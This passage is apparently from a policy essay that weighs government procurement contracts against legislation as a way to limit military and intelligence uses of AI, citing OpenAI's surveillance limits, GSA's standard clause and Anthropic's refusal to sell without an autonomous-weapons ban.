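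The case for contracts is that they can set limits when Congress has not acted. Within days of signing, OpenAI had an agreed limit on tracking Americans through purchased data. Congress had failed to legislate on such purchases two years earlier. US officials also described an exception for Americans' data in the contract being prepared for the NSA. These limits may be incomplete, but Pentagon lawyers have to take them into account, and waiting for a statute would have left no limits at all. Usage limits also address a product's weaknesses, which the developer often understands before a legislature does.

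GSA's experience slightly complicates Tillipman's argument. A standard clause is also a procurement tool, but GSA published its drafts, took two rounds of comments, and within seven months dropped the two terms that conflicted most with developers' policies. None of the Pentagon's agreements received as much public deliberation. The clause is still less secure than a statute, because a later administrator could restore the March language through another deviation.

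Procurement seems well suited to questions about the product, such as how an agency tests a new version, how much notice it gets of a change and who may read its logs. Buyers and sellers ordinarily settle such questions, and the answers should change as the technology does. Procurement seems less suited to deciding whether the military may compile a record of everyone who attended a political rally. The people in that record are not parties to the contract and cannot enforce it, and under the present system, whether the record is allowed could depend on which company's model the analyst uses.

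The argument that contracts can set limits while Congress doesn't act also depends on the government agreeing to those limits. In 2026, it accepted OpenAI's surveillance language but not Anthropic's flat ban on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could only decline to sell on the government's terms, and the Pentagon bought from its competitors. Contracts are therefore a reasonable stopgap for limits the government will accept, but only Congress or a court can impose limits it opposes.
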